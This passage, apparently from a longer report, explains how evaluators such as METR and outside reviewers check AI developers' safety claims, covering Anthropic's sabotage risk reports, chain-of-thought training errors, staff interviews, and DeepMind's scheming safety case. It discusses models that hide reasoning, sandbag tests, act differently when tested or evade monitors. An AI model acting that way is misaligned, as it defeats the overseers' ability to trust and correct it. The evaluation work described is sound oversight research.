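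The correction affected one of the report's main arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have picked up signs of any deceptive motive. If training had taught the model not to write down deceptive thoughts, their absence from its chain of thought would be less reassuring. METR still listed this as a significant issue in its published review, but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and earlier models hadn't caused serious trouble.

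There is no sign that anybody lied. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a commentary from an AI safety research group, attributes the Opus 4 problem to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid this kind of training. A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have recorded a doubtful assumption as confirmed. The request for detail worked because somebody had to check the facts to answer it.

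METR had less success with its question about computing power. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. One way to judge this is to compare their "effective compute", the amount of computation each would have needed if the algorithms had stayed the same. Anthropic initially told METR a little about how it made its estimates. It later explained how it had estimated some of the inputs, and whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test matched predictions from early in training. This gave METR more chances to spot an inconsistency, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic disclosed in its public report that it had shared such an estimate, but it kept the estimate secret.

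For the question about monitors, METR considered testing them itself on a dataset it had collected of models misbehaving. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the dataset didn't closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR also interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but most of the written answers were not independently tested.

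### What the falling number of issues measures

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. These counts don't show that questioning fixed about half of the report's problems.

Some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had gone. If four were new, for example, 15 of the original issues had gone. Anthropic also dealt with some issues in conversation or in other written exchanges, so not every change can be attributed to the checklist. METR decided what counted as an issue and how serious it was, so the count partly depends on how METR divided up its objections.

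An issue can also disappear either because the developer provides better evidence or because it rewords the report to claim less. Both make the report more accurate, but only better evidence gives outsiders more reason to think the model is safe. The corrected answer about training pressure is therefore more informative than the totals, because outsiders can follow it from the question through the investigation to the revised text.

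Anthropic said the core team behind its report largely agreed with METR's review and the internal review, but did not endorse every concern in them. The team thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but decided to publish anyway.

### The questions about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic asked METR to review another sabotage risk report, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a faster exchange. METR received the draft on 11 February, asked about more than two dozen points, and shared its own draft review two weeks later. Some questions led to several rounds of messages. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March.

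METR marked the places where a private answer had changed its assessment, which makes it possible to see what the questions achieved.

Some answers resolved METR's questions. Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but left the score out of its report because it didn't think the test had brought out the model's full ability. METR asked for the score, learned that it was low, and dropped the issue.

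Other answers reduced a concern without removing it. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR thought the report included too little information about the scan and initially called this a significant issue. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic described the results, additional scans and some human checking. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments. In a basic human review, those environments didn't seem more worrying than the rest.

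Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed less well than the report stated. The answer made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments in the report had errors that nobody had caught.

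A truthful answer can also weaken the developer's case. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that the older model's record was reassuring. It gave METR private information about how training and scale had changed between the two. Partly because of that information, METR concluded that the older model's behaviour couldn't provide strong assurance about the newer one.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), updated for the March draft, kept its two main objections, that Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR was still uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Questions can get a company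 to share results it already has and to write more clearly, but they can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has run.

METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended that readers use the one for the February draft, since it covers the report as METR originally received it. Each review has an appendix on how the two differ, so readers can see which objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised its report.

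### The trouble with "not known"

Several checklist items concern whether the developer knows of a problem. One assumption is that the model "is not known to possess" capabilities that METR has no means of testing. The wording is fair to the developer, because no company can promise that its model has no undiscovered abilities. But the answer then covers only what the company knows, which may be very little if it hasn't looked.

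For example, suppose one model in five has a particular fault. A company that searches carefully finds the fault in nine out of ten models that have it, while a company that waits for staff to notice finds it in one out of ten. If neither company has found the fault in its model, both can honestly answer "none known", but the chance that the fault is present is about 2% at the careful company and 18% at the other. A form with a box marked "confirmed" would hide this difference.

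Redwood Research describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed the chain of thought to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It went unnoticed for a long time, during which a manager could have sincerely replied that the company knew of no such problem. A separate error had already affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples.

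Redwood Research suggested that reading 100 random samples of what the reward calculation received would probably have caught the larger error, provided that the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of samples contain the fault, the chance that none of 100 random samples contains it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error, at a rate of 0.01%, would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples, and a 95% chance of finding it would take around 30,000 samples. Redwood Research also proposed an automated check in which engineers change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes.

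It admitted that it was speculating about what had happened inside Anthropic, and noted that the company's risk report didn't rely heavily on the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of mistake, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that the models scoring some of its recent models had also been able to read those models' chains of thought. This shows that a company can discover such a fault well after training, though not that OpenAI gave METR a wrong answer.

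An evaluator should ask how the company looked for a problem as well as whether it found one. "Have you trained on the chain of thought?" is easy to answer with "no". It would be more useful to ask what check would have revealed such training, when the company last ran it, and which training runs it covered. If the company has no such check, an answer of "none known" should count for little.

### Narrow answers and missing questions

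A careful writer can also answer a slightly different question from the one asked. METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the pilot risk report or the documents it relied on. According to METR's summary, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety framework related to sabotage risks or safeguards. That answer would not cover an employee's complaint that the report was misleading, if the complaint did not allege a breach of the framework. Nothing suggests that anyone made such a complaint, and the difference may come from METR's summary rather than Anthropic's reply. But an evaluator who receives a reply like this should repeat the original question.

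Words such as "negligible", "direct" and "drastically" cause similar trouble because they leave the developer to decide what they mean. Two honest people could disagree about whether training pressure was negligible, but they would have less to disagree about if the question asked for the share of training episodes in which the reward calculation had access to the chain of thought. Anthropic eventually reported such a share, 8%, for Mythos Preview, which allowed outsiders to discuss whether it was large.

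Long, precise questions have their own weakness, because a single answer can cover more than one claim. METR's checklist item on hidden computation makes several, including one about how the model works and one about whether the developer has reason to believe the model could do complex reasoning without showing it. A developer that answers "confirmed" might have thought carefully about only one of them. The developer should have to answer each part separately and name whoever checked it.

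None of this helps with questions that nobody thinks to ask. METR's catch-all item is meant to cover these, but it relies on the developer to judge what researchers would consider essential. In the pilot review, METR found some of its best questions by following up on statements in the unredacted draft, other internal materials and the checklist answers. It also got permission to speak to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. A checklist is likely to work much better after the evaluator has read the company's documents and talked to other people who have examined the model.

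### Who gets to see the answers

Most of these answers remain private. METR published the assumptions it put to Anthropic in 2025, but not the answers or which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Private correspondence about Opus 4.6 contained information that was not in Anthropic's public report, and METR did not assess whether each piece should have been included. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that another Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR again asked more than two dozen questions for that review.

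Confidentiality makes it easier for a developer to answer frankly, particularly about training methods that competitors would like to copy. But it also means that very few people can notice if an answer is false, because former employees and others who could contradict it haven't seen it.

Some questioners publish the answers they receive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, releases companies' answers to its safety survey. In the US, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission question listed companies about their filings in comment letters, and the Commission later releases the letters and the companies' replies. Publication lets anyone compare an answer with what comes out later, though it doesn't verify the answer and may encourage companies to write more guardedly. AI evaluators could make some of this comparison possible by publishing whether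 the developer confirmed each assumption and keeping only the sensitive explanations private.

METR has since gone beyond asking about one model at a time. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence about their internal use of AI. The subjects include incidents involving a developer's own AI agents, whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. People who work with the agents every day may know things about all three subjects that the person filling in a questionnaire never hears.

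## Interviews with the developer's staff

An evaluator can learn what the developer's staff know by interviewing them privately. If the staff haven't read the company's written answers, the interviews also test those answers. The evaluator asks each person about the same facts and notes where their account differs from the company's.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, class staff interviews as "operational information", along with incident records and process walkthroughs. A policy describes how a company means to work, while operational information can reveal how staff adapt or bypass a control under pressure. The paper's example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited in its 2017 data breach.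 An auditor who read only the documents might not have found the problem.

### Asking before people have seen the answers

An employee who has read the company's answer may repeat it because they know it is true, because they assume a colleague checked it, or because they don't want to contradict their employer. The evaluator has no good way to tell which, so the interviews need to take place before employees read the answer.

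The wording of a question can also reveal the company's answer. An employee who is asked "Is it right that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought?" learns what the company has said and is encouraged to agree. An open question such as "What does the scoring program receive as input during training?" avoids this, and an engineer who answers it might describe a problem without realising that it contradicts the company's claim.

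During its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR read Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist and then asked to hold structured interviews with employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check for possible misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. It also let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations. METR had managed to interview one employee by the time it finished its review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the checklist answers and what that employee believed to be true.

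### How much one interview can show

Suppose one of a company's answers is wrong, and 20% of the staff who work in the area know it. Interviewing five people from that area, chosen at random, gives a 67% chance of reaching at least one who knows, and interviewing ten gives an 89% chance.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong. On these figures, if everyone who knows about the error would mention it and nobody would wrongly contradict a correct answer, one interview consistent with the answer lowers that chance to about 17%, and ten lower it to under 3%. METR's single interview was therefore worth having, but it could not have changed a careful reader's mind by much.

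Relying on volunteers makes the result harder to interpret. If staff who know about the error are half as likely to volunteer as their colleagues, perhaps because they fear trouble, they will make up 11% of the volunteers instead of 20%. If they are twice as likely to volunteer, because they want somebody to hear about it, they will make up a third. The evaluator doesn't know which is closer to the truth. It would be better for the evaluator to pick interviewees from an organisation chart, including people from each team whose work the answers describe.

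The interviewee's knowledge also limits what a consistent interview can confirm. METR's checklist covered how Anthropic trained the model, what tools the model had, and whether anyone had seen it deliberately fail tests. Few employees would know about all of these first-hand, and METR did not publish which items its interviewee could speak to. An evaluator should record "doesn't know" separately from "agrees", so that an employee's lack of knowledge isn't counted as support.

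Evaluators can also improve the written answers by announcing the interviews when they send the questionnaire. A manager who knows that an evaluator may question any member of the team has a good reason to check with the team before answering. METR couldn't have had this benefit because it asked for its interviews only after it had the answers.

### The survey of 16 employees

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold in its safety framework for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Automated tests were no longer useful for this because the model did too well on most of them. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of its own staff, which 16 people answered.

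Survey respondents judged whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and organises its work). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This one also included general research and maintenance staff, because heavy users' jobs might be unusually easy to automate.

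Five people gave answers other than "unlikely". Several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views but did not report doing the same with the other 11.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
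| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

According to the system card, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The card included the original split but summarised the result as 0 of 16. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. The report cited the survey as one of several pieces of evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

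The last row of the table comes from METR, which reviewed this part of the risk report in March and April 2026. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and rated this a significant issue. It dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

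As a measure of opinion, 15 out of 16 is hardly different from 16 out of 16, but no outsider could have found the missing answer in the published documents, which presented the matter as settled. METR learned of it because Anthropic privately shared details of the follow-up as well as the result.

### How the survey could have shaped its own result

METR had a more serious objection to the choice of answers. The lowest option on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 had chosen it, they might have believed that the model had a substantial chance of crossing the threshold, so their answers wouldn't support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

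METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately. Its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about such effects, especially when they had spent little time with a model and had to estimate the most it could do after further improvements. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that some of the use its staff described involved earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

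Other features of the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The title referred to "ASL 4", the safety level at which Anthropic's framework calls for stricter safeguards, and the opening line described the survey as a main input to the ASL 4 decision. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated both this framing and the small number of participants as minor issues.

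It also rated the selective follow-up as minor, but the effect could be large in a survey of this size. For example, four of the 16 people might really think replacement is likely and 12 think it is unlikely. If two of the four misread the question and tick "unlikely", and three of the 12 misread it and tick "likely", the survey shows five people on the "likely" side and 11 on the other, as Anthropic's did. Contacting only those five would correct three mistakes and leave two people who think replacement is likely, whereas contacting everyone would find all four.

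Anthropic had a sensible reason to contact people whose answers seemed inconsistent, but an answer of "unlikely" can be inconsistent too. Staff estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and someone who reported a very large gain while calling replacement unlikely might also have misunderstood something. A fair follow-up would look for inconsistencies in both directions, or include a random sample of the people who gave the expected answer.

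METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to expect strong pressure in these follow-ups, though it had seen only summaries of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, was more critical in a comment that thezvi reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He didn't expect the model to be dangerous, but he called the evidence flimsy and saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure.

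Anthropic was fairly open about the weakness of its case. It called the argument for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that it had not decided in advance what survey result would be enough. It expected a model over the threshold to receive "many" positive answers. Because it set no number, nobody can say whether the original five out of 16 should have counted as "many."

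METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. An AI system could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. The system wouldn't have replaced the researchers, but it could speed up AI development enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had results from its own evaluations, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated an important scientific field. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped persuade METR. If it had only had the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so Anthropic had to rely on the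 survey more in its release decision than METR did in its review.

The conclusion also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic later surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and one thought it was already a drop-in replacement, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting signs that its models' ability to carry out automated research and development was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

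### Honest people who are wrong

A staff member's manner in an interview is an unreliable guide to whether they are lying. An honest engineer may be nervous about contradicting their employer or speaking to an auditor, and a spokesperson may calmly give a misleading answer they have rehearsed.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 safety claims were false. An interviewer who judged these claims by the speaker's manner, and correctly classified 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, would accept 56 claims, of which eight, or 14%, would be false. The interviewer would reject the other 44, of which 32, or nearly three-quarters, would be true.

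Even a perfect lie detector would miss most false claims if most of them are honest mistakes. Suppose that staff make 100 claims, of which 20 are false but only five are lies. The detector would catch all five lies, but 15 of the remaining 95 claims, or 16%, would still be false. Asking for the evidence behind a claim can expose both lies and mistakes, and it doesn't require the interviewer to accuse anyone.

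Staff can sincerely be wrong about productivity, for example, or describe it in incompatible ways. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview included a reported fourfold gain in staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the figure means and whether Anthropic as an institution endorses it. On one straightforward reading, it means the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI help but could each work four hours for every hour they work now. Redwood Research says a gain that large would radically shorten its forecasts of how long advanced AI will take to arrive.

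An employee who claims to be four times as productive with AI might mean only that some tasks are four times as fast. If writing code takes up 40% of a person's week and AI makes that part four times as fast, the same work takes 70% of the time it used to, so the person's overall output rises by a factor of about 1.4. Either "four times" or "1.4 times" could be an honest answer to "how much more productive are you?" An interviewer should ask which tasks became faster, how long they took before, and what the person did with the time saved. The interviewer can then check at least some of the answers against project records.

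### An interview about a safety test

An auditor is about to interview the engineer who tested the invented filter described earlier, which blocked 99% of test requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor already has the test log, which contains two runs. In the first, the filter blocked 920 of 1,000 requests, or 92%. Somebody then removed 200 requests, and in the second run the filter blocked 792 of the remaining 800, or 99%.

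The auditor keeps the log out of sight and starts with an open request: "Please take me through this test, from the first version to the figure in the system card." The engineer describes how the team wrote the requests, ran the filter and recorded the score. The auditor lets the engineer finish without correcting anything, and notes which parts the engineer saw first-hand and which the engineer heard from colleagues.

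The auditor then asks narrower questions. How many times did the team run the full test? Did the list of requests change between runs? Who could change it, and would they have known which requests had got past the filter? The auditor also asks whether the log includes trial runs, since an incomplete or experimental run could explain an unexpected entry. The engineer says there was one full run and the list didn't change, as far as they know.

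The auditor shows the engineer the log only after hearing that account, and then asks how the two fit together. If the auditor had shown the log first, a dishonest engineer could have built a story around it, and an honest one might have relied on it instead of memory, leaving the auditor without an independent account.

The removals could account for the whole improvement. The filter let through 80 requests in the earlier run and eight in the later one. If the 200 removed requests included 72 of those 80, the score would rise from 92% to 99% without any change to the filter. The mismatch doesn't prove that the engineer lied. The auditor should ask the engineer for an explanation and then check it.

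| Possible explanation | How the auditor could check | What it would mean for the 99% figure |
|---|---|---|
| The removed requests were harmless and didn't belong in the test | Read the 200 requests, starting with any that the filter let through | The figure may be fair, but the system card should mention the change |
| Somebody removed requests because the filter had let them through | Find the message or record that led to the change and see what its author knew | The figure is misleading |
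| The team also improved the filter between the runs | Compare the two versions of the filter and run both on all 1,000 requests | Part of the improvement may be real |

Another team may have edited the list without the engineer knowing. In that case, the engineer answered honestly but the figure could still be misleading, and the most useful result of the interview would be the name of someone else to talk to.

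If the auditor holds back evidence, an employee may feel ambushed, stop cooperating, and warn colleagues to say as little as possible. The auditor can reduce this risk by giving notice of the subject, explaining that some questions will concern records, and allowing corrections after the interview. If the engineer checks their notes that evening and finds the earlier run, the auditor should record both the original answer and the correction. People forget things, and treating every correction as an admission of guilt would discourage them from making any.

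### Making it safe to answer

Employees have to consider how an honest answer could hurt them, even when nobody threatens them. In the Anthropic survey, five people gave less reassuring answers, and the company then contacted them directly about their views. However friendly those messages were, staff who know about them may expect that answering "likely" rather than "unlikely" next time will lead to further questions. An outside evaluator could run such a survey, keep the names to itself, and do the follow-up.

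Removing a name from a quotation may not hide who said it. If only three people understand how a particular monitor works, a detailed criticism of it will point to those three. With a single interviewee, as in METR's review, managers could identify the person even from a statement that "an employee" disagreed. Evaluators may also have to let the developer read their report before publishing it.

One way to protect an employee's identity is to treat their comment as a lead. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week in March, the evaluator can ask the company for all the monitor's records from January to June. The report can then cite the records without mentioning the engineer. The evaluator could also invite many more people than it plans to interview and not tell the company who accepted, so that an invitation would give managers little idea of who had spoken.

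Companies have legitimate reasons to want some control over these conversations. Gomez and colleagues point out that interviews and internal messages can expose weaknesses that would be highly damaging if made public. An evaluator therefore has to protect the information from outsiders as well as the source from the employer. Before an interview starts, the evaluator should tell the interviewee about any limits on this protection, including whether a court or regulator could demand the interview notes.

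Protection against retaliation matters most when an employee thinks the company has misled people. Anthropic told METR in 2025 that its whistleblowing policies covered the sabotage risk report. Company policies are useful, but the employer writes them and usually decides whether someone has broken them. Laws can offer stronger protection, but they often cover only reports to particular recipients, such as a regulator, so an employee's answer to a private evaluator may not qualify.

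The developer could resolve much of this uncertainty before the interviews by telling staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from answering the evaluator's questions. It could also promise in writing that it won't punish anyone for answering or try to find out what they said. If the developer refuses to make that promise, the evaluator can report the refusal alongside the interview findings.

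## Challenging the safety argument

A developer can answer every question truthfully and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model. For example, an engineer may correctly remember a test score that the log confirms, but the test may have little to do with how people use the product. Questions about individual facts may not expose this mistake, because it is in the reasoning. Outsiders can examine that reasoning only if the developer writes it out in full.

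### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One format for writing it, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), keeps those three parts separate.

For the invented filter, the top claim might be that customers can't get serious help with biological weapons from the company's products. Two smaller claims support it: the filter blocks nearly all such requests, and it runs on every product. The evidence for the first is the 99% test result, and the evidence for the second is a set of configuration records. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough to establish each smaller claim, and why the smaller claims together are enough to establish the top one.

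A reviewer looks for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a claim or inference if they held. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a customer getting weapons advice past the filter. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the support for a claim, such as the discovery that every test request was in blunt English. The filter might still work well, but the developer could no longer cite the 99% figure as evidence of that.

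*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method for building and checking these cases. Under this method, developers search systematically for defeaters and record the doubts, and the answers to them, in the case itself. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Outside reviewers later applied Assurance 2.0 to the safety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what they found.

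Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents, whereas METR had been able to ask Anthropic dozens of questions.

DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at getting around oversight) and at least basic situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm, so a reviewer has to challenge the premises.

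The words "at least one" seem to give the argument a safety margin, since DeepMind could be wrong about one ability and still be right overall. The size of that margin depends on whether errors about the two abilities, stealth and situational awareness, could have the same cause. Suppose that, for each ability, there is a 20% chance that the tests wrongly indicate the model lacks it. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of both is 4%. But if half of each 20% comes from the possibility that the model deliberately fails both sets of tests, the chance of both errors is about 11%. DeepMind itself listed deliberate failure, or sandbagging, as a possible problem for both sets.

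### Pinning down the claim

Barrett and colleagues began with the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind wrote more cautiously elsewhere in its paper that the model was "almost certainly incapable", and it usually confined the argument to harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the top claim broadly because it assumed oversight would stop a misaligned model whether or not it was scheming. However, most of the evidence concerned scheming.

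The case also covered "internal deployment" without specifying who would use the model. If that meant DeepMind's own staff, the model could affect one research organisation. If it meant all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, the model might work on Android, Chrome and Gmail. DeepMind did not say whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and monitors.

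"Severe harm" had no threshold. In a separate paper, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers needed a threshold to continue, so they set their own at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a scale used by the UK's National Protective Security Authority.

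A reviewer who doesn't first establish exactly what the developer is claiming, including how severe a harm must be to count, can waste weeks attacking a claim the developer never meant to make. Settling this early also prevents the developer from answering a counter-example by later saying that the harm wasn't severe enough.

### Listing the doubts

Two reviewers then went through the argument step by step. Each took one branch, listed its defeaters, and criticised the other's list.

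DeepMind had already identified about half of the defeaters on the combined list. It had acknowledged, for example, that AI systems can act faster than the people overseeing them, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that it had compared the model with very few humans. Most of the reviewers' additions concerned differences between the model DeepMind tested and the system its staff would use. A model that is poor at discovering facts about its surroundings doesn't need to discover them if somebody puts them in its instructions. It may also need less stealth if the software around it breaks a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent.

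DeepMind said its case would hold in the near future despite the doubts it had listed, but it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues allow some doubts to remain at the end of a safety case, provided somebody has assessed the risk and openly accepted it. This is a sensible standard. Readers need to know which limitations could overturn the conclusion, even when a long list of them can make a report look candid.

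### Does severe harm require great stealth?

The premise about stealth is worth examining because DeepMind's tests matter much less if it is wrong. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. If a company watches its AI systems at least as closely, a misaligned system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to sabotage the company.

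In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for this evidence in the paper and found only a short paragraph drawing the comparison with employees.

They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither company needed exceptional stealth to cause this damage, because each had access to an important system and the usual checks failed.

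The CrowdStrike outage is a better counter-example than Knight Capital's loss, which was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as their threshold for severe harm. Knight Capital's loss shows how quickly a bad change can do damage, but it doesn't refute the premise. Whether the CrowdStrike outage refutes it also depends on the threshold, because an outage costing billions is severe under the reviewers' definition but might not be under DeepMind's phrase about harming humanity.

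Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with a model that causes harm on purpose. A defender of the premise could argue that an accident shows only that one bad change got through, and that a saboteur who needs a particular change to get through has a harder job. But a model may have many more chances than an employee. If human checkers miss one dangerous change in every 1,000, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The model would still need enough stealth to make the attempts that were caught look like honest mistakes. The main disagreement is over how much stealth that takes, and neither the two accidents nor DeepMind's comparison with employees settles it.

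The reviewers also worked out their own scenarios in which a model causes a disaster. In one, an engineer lets a coding assistant modify software on a system close to live operations. The assistant changes some settings, a colleague approves the change because it passes the automated checks, and the new settings later cause a cascading failure at Google Cloud. Stealth and situational awareness would help a model do this, but the reviewers judged that neither was necessary. The harm could therefore happen even if DeepMind's tests were completely accurate. However, a model that causes an outage by mistake isn't scheming, so this objection challenges DeepMind's broad top claim but not a narrower one about scheming.

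### How strongly the tests support the claim

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule uses the same comparison. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a measure of this type because it treats claims and counter-claims symmetrically, so its users have to consider how the evidence might count against a claim.

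| Claim | Support from the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate | Some tasks do test covering tracks and evading monitors |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate | It performed poorly on the most relevant tasks |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak | Tools and other software might add to its abilities in use |
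| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak | The tasks cover a narrow range of behaviour |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails those tasks | Moderate | It didn't reliably show the behaviour they measure |
| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak | Awareness could build up over several sessions, or come from its instructions |

One set of test results can support a narrow claim much better than a broad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the tested skill fails a task 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 20% of the time. If a reviewer is initially 50% confident that a model lacks the skill, a failure would raise that confidence to about 83%. Now suppose that a model that could be dangerous in real use, with its tools and memory, would still fail this artificial task 70% of the time, while a model that isn't dangerous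 would fail 95% of the time. The same failure would raise the reviewer's confidence that the model isn't dangerous from 50% to only about 58%.

Counting similar tests separately can make weak evidence look strong. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Barrett and colleagues treated the 11 tests as about three distinct ones. In the example, 11 independent failures would raise a reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 97%, while three would raise it to about 71%.

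The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests useful. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get past an automated monitor. They gave less weight to a long strategic task, because a model that plans badly would fail it even if it was stealthy. They thought a test of whether models could sway human decisions measured persuasion more than stealth. In that test, models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, which gives little reassurance about human oversight.

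Barrett and colleagues published these judgements in words because they thought precise likelihoods would be too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to look at it from several angles, but that the results weren't directly useful. A reviewer with little time could probably get most of the benefit by asking the developer what else could explain each test result.

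### Three counter-cases

A counter-case gathers separate objections into an argument of its own. In the terminology of Assurance 2.0, it is a full case for the opposite of the top claim, which here would mean arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues attempted something easier, which was to show that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion. They wrote three:

- DeepMind's test results can't establish that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, because the tests are narrow, overlap with one another, and could miss a model that failed on purpose.
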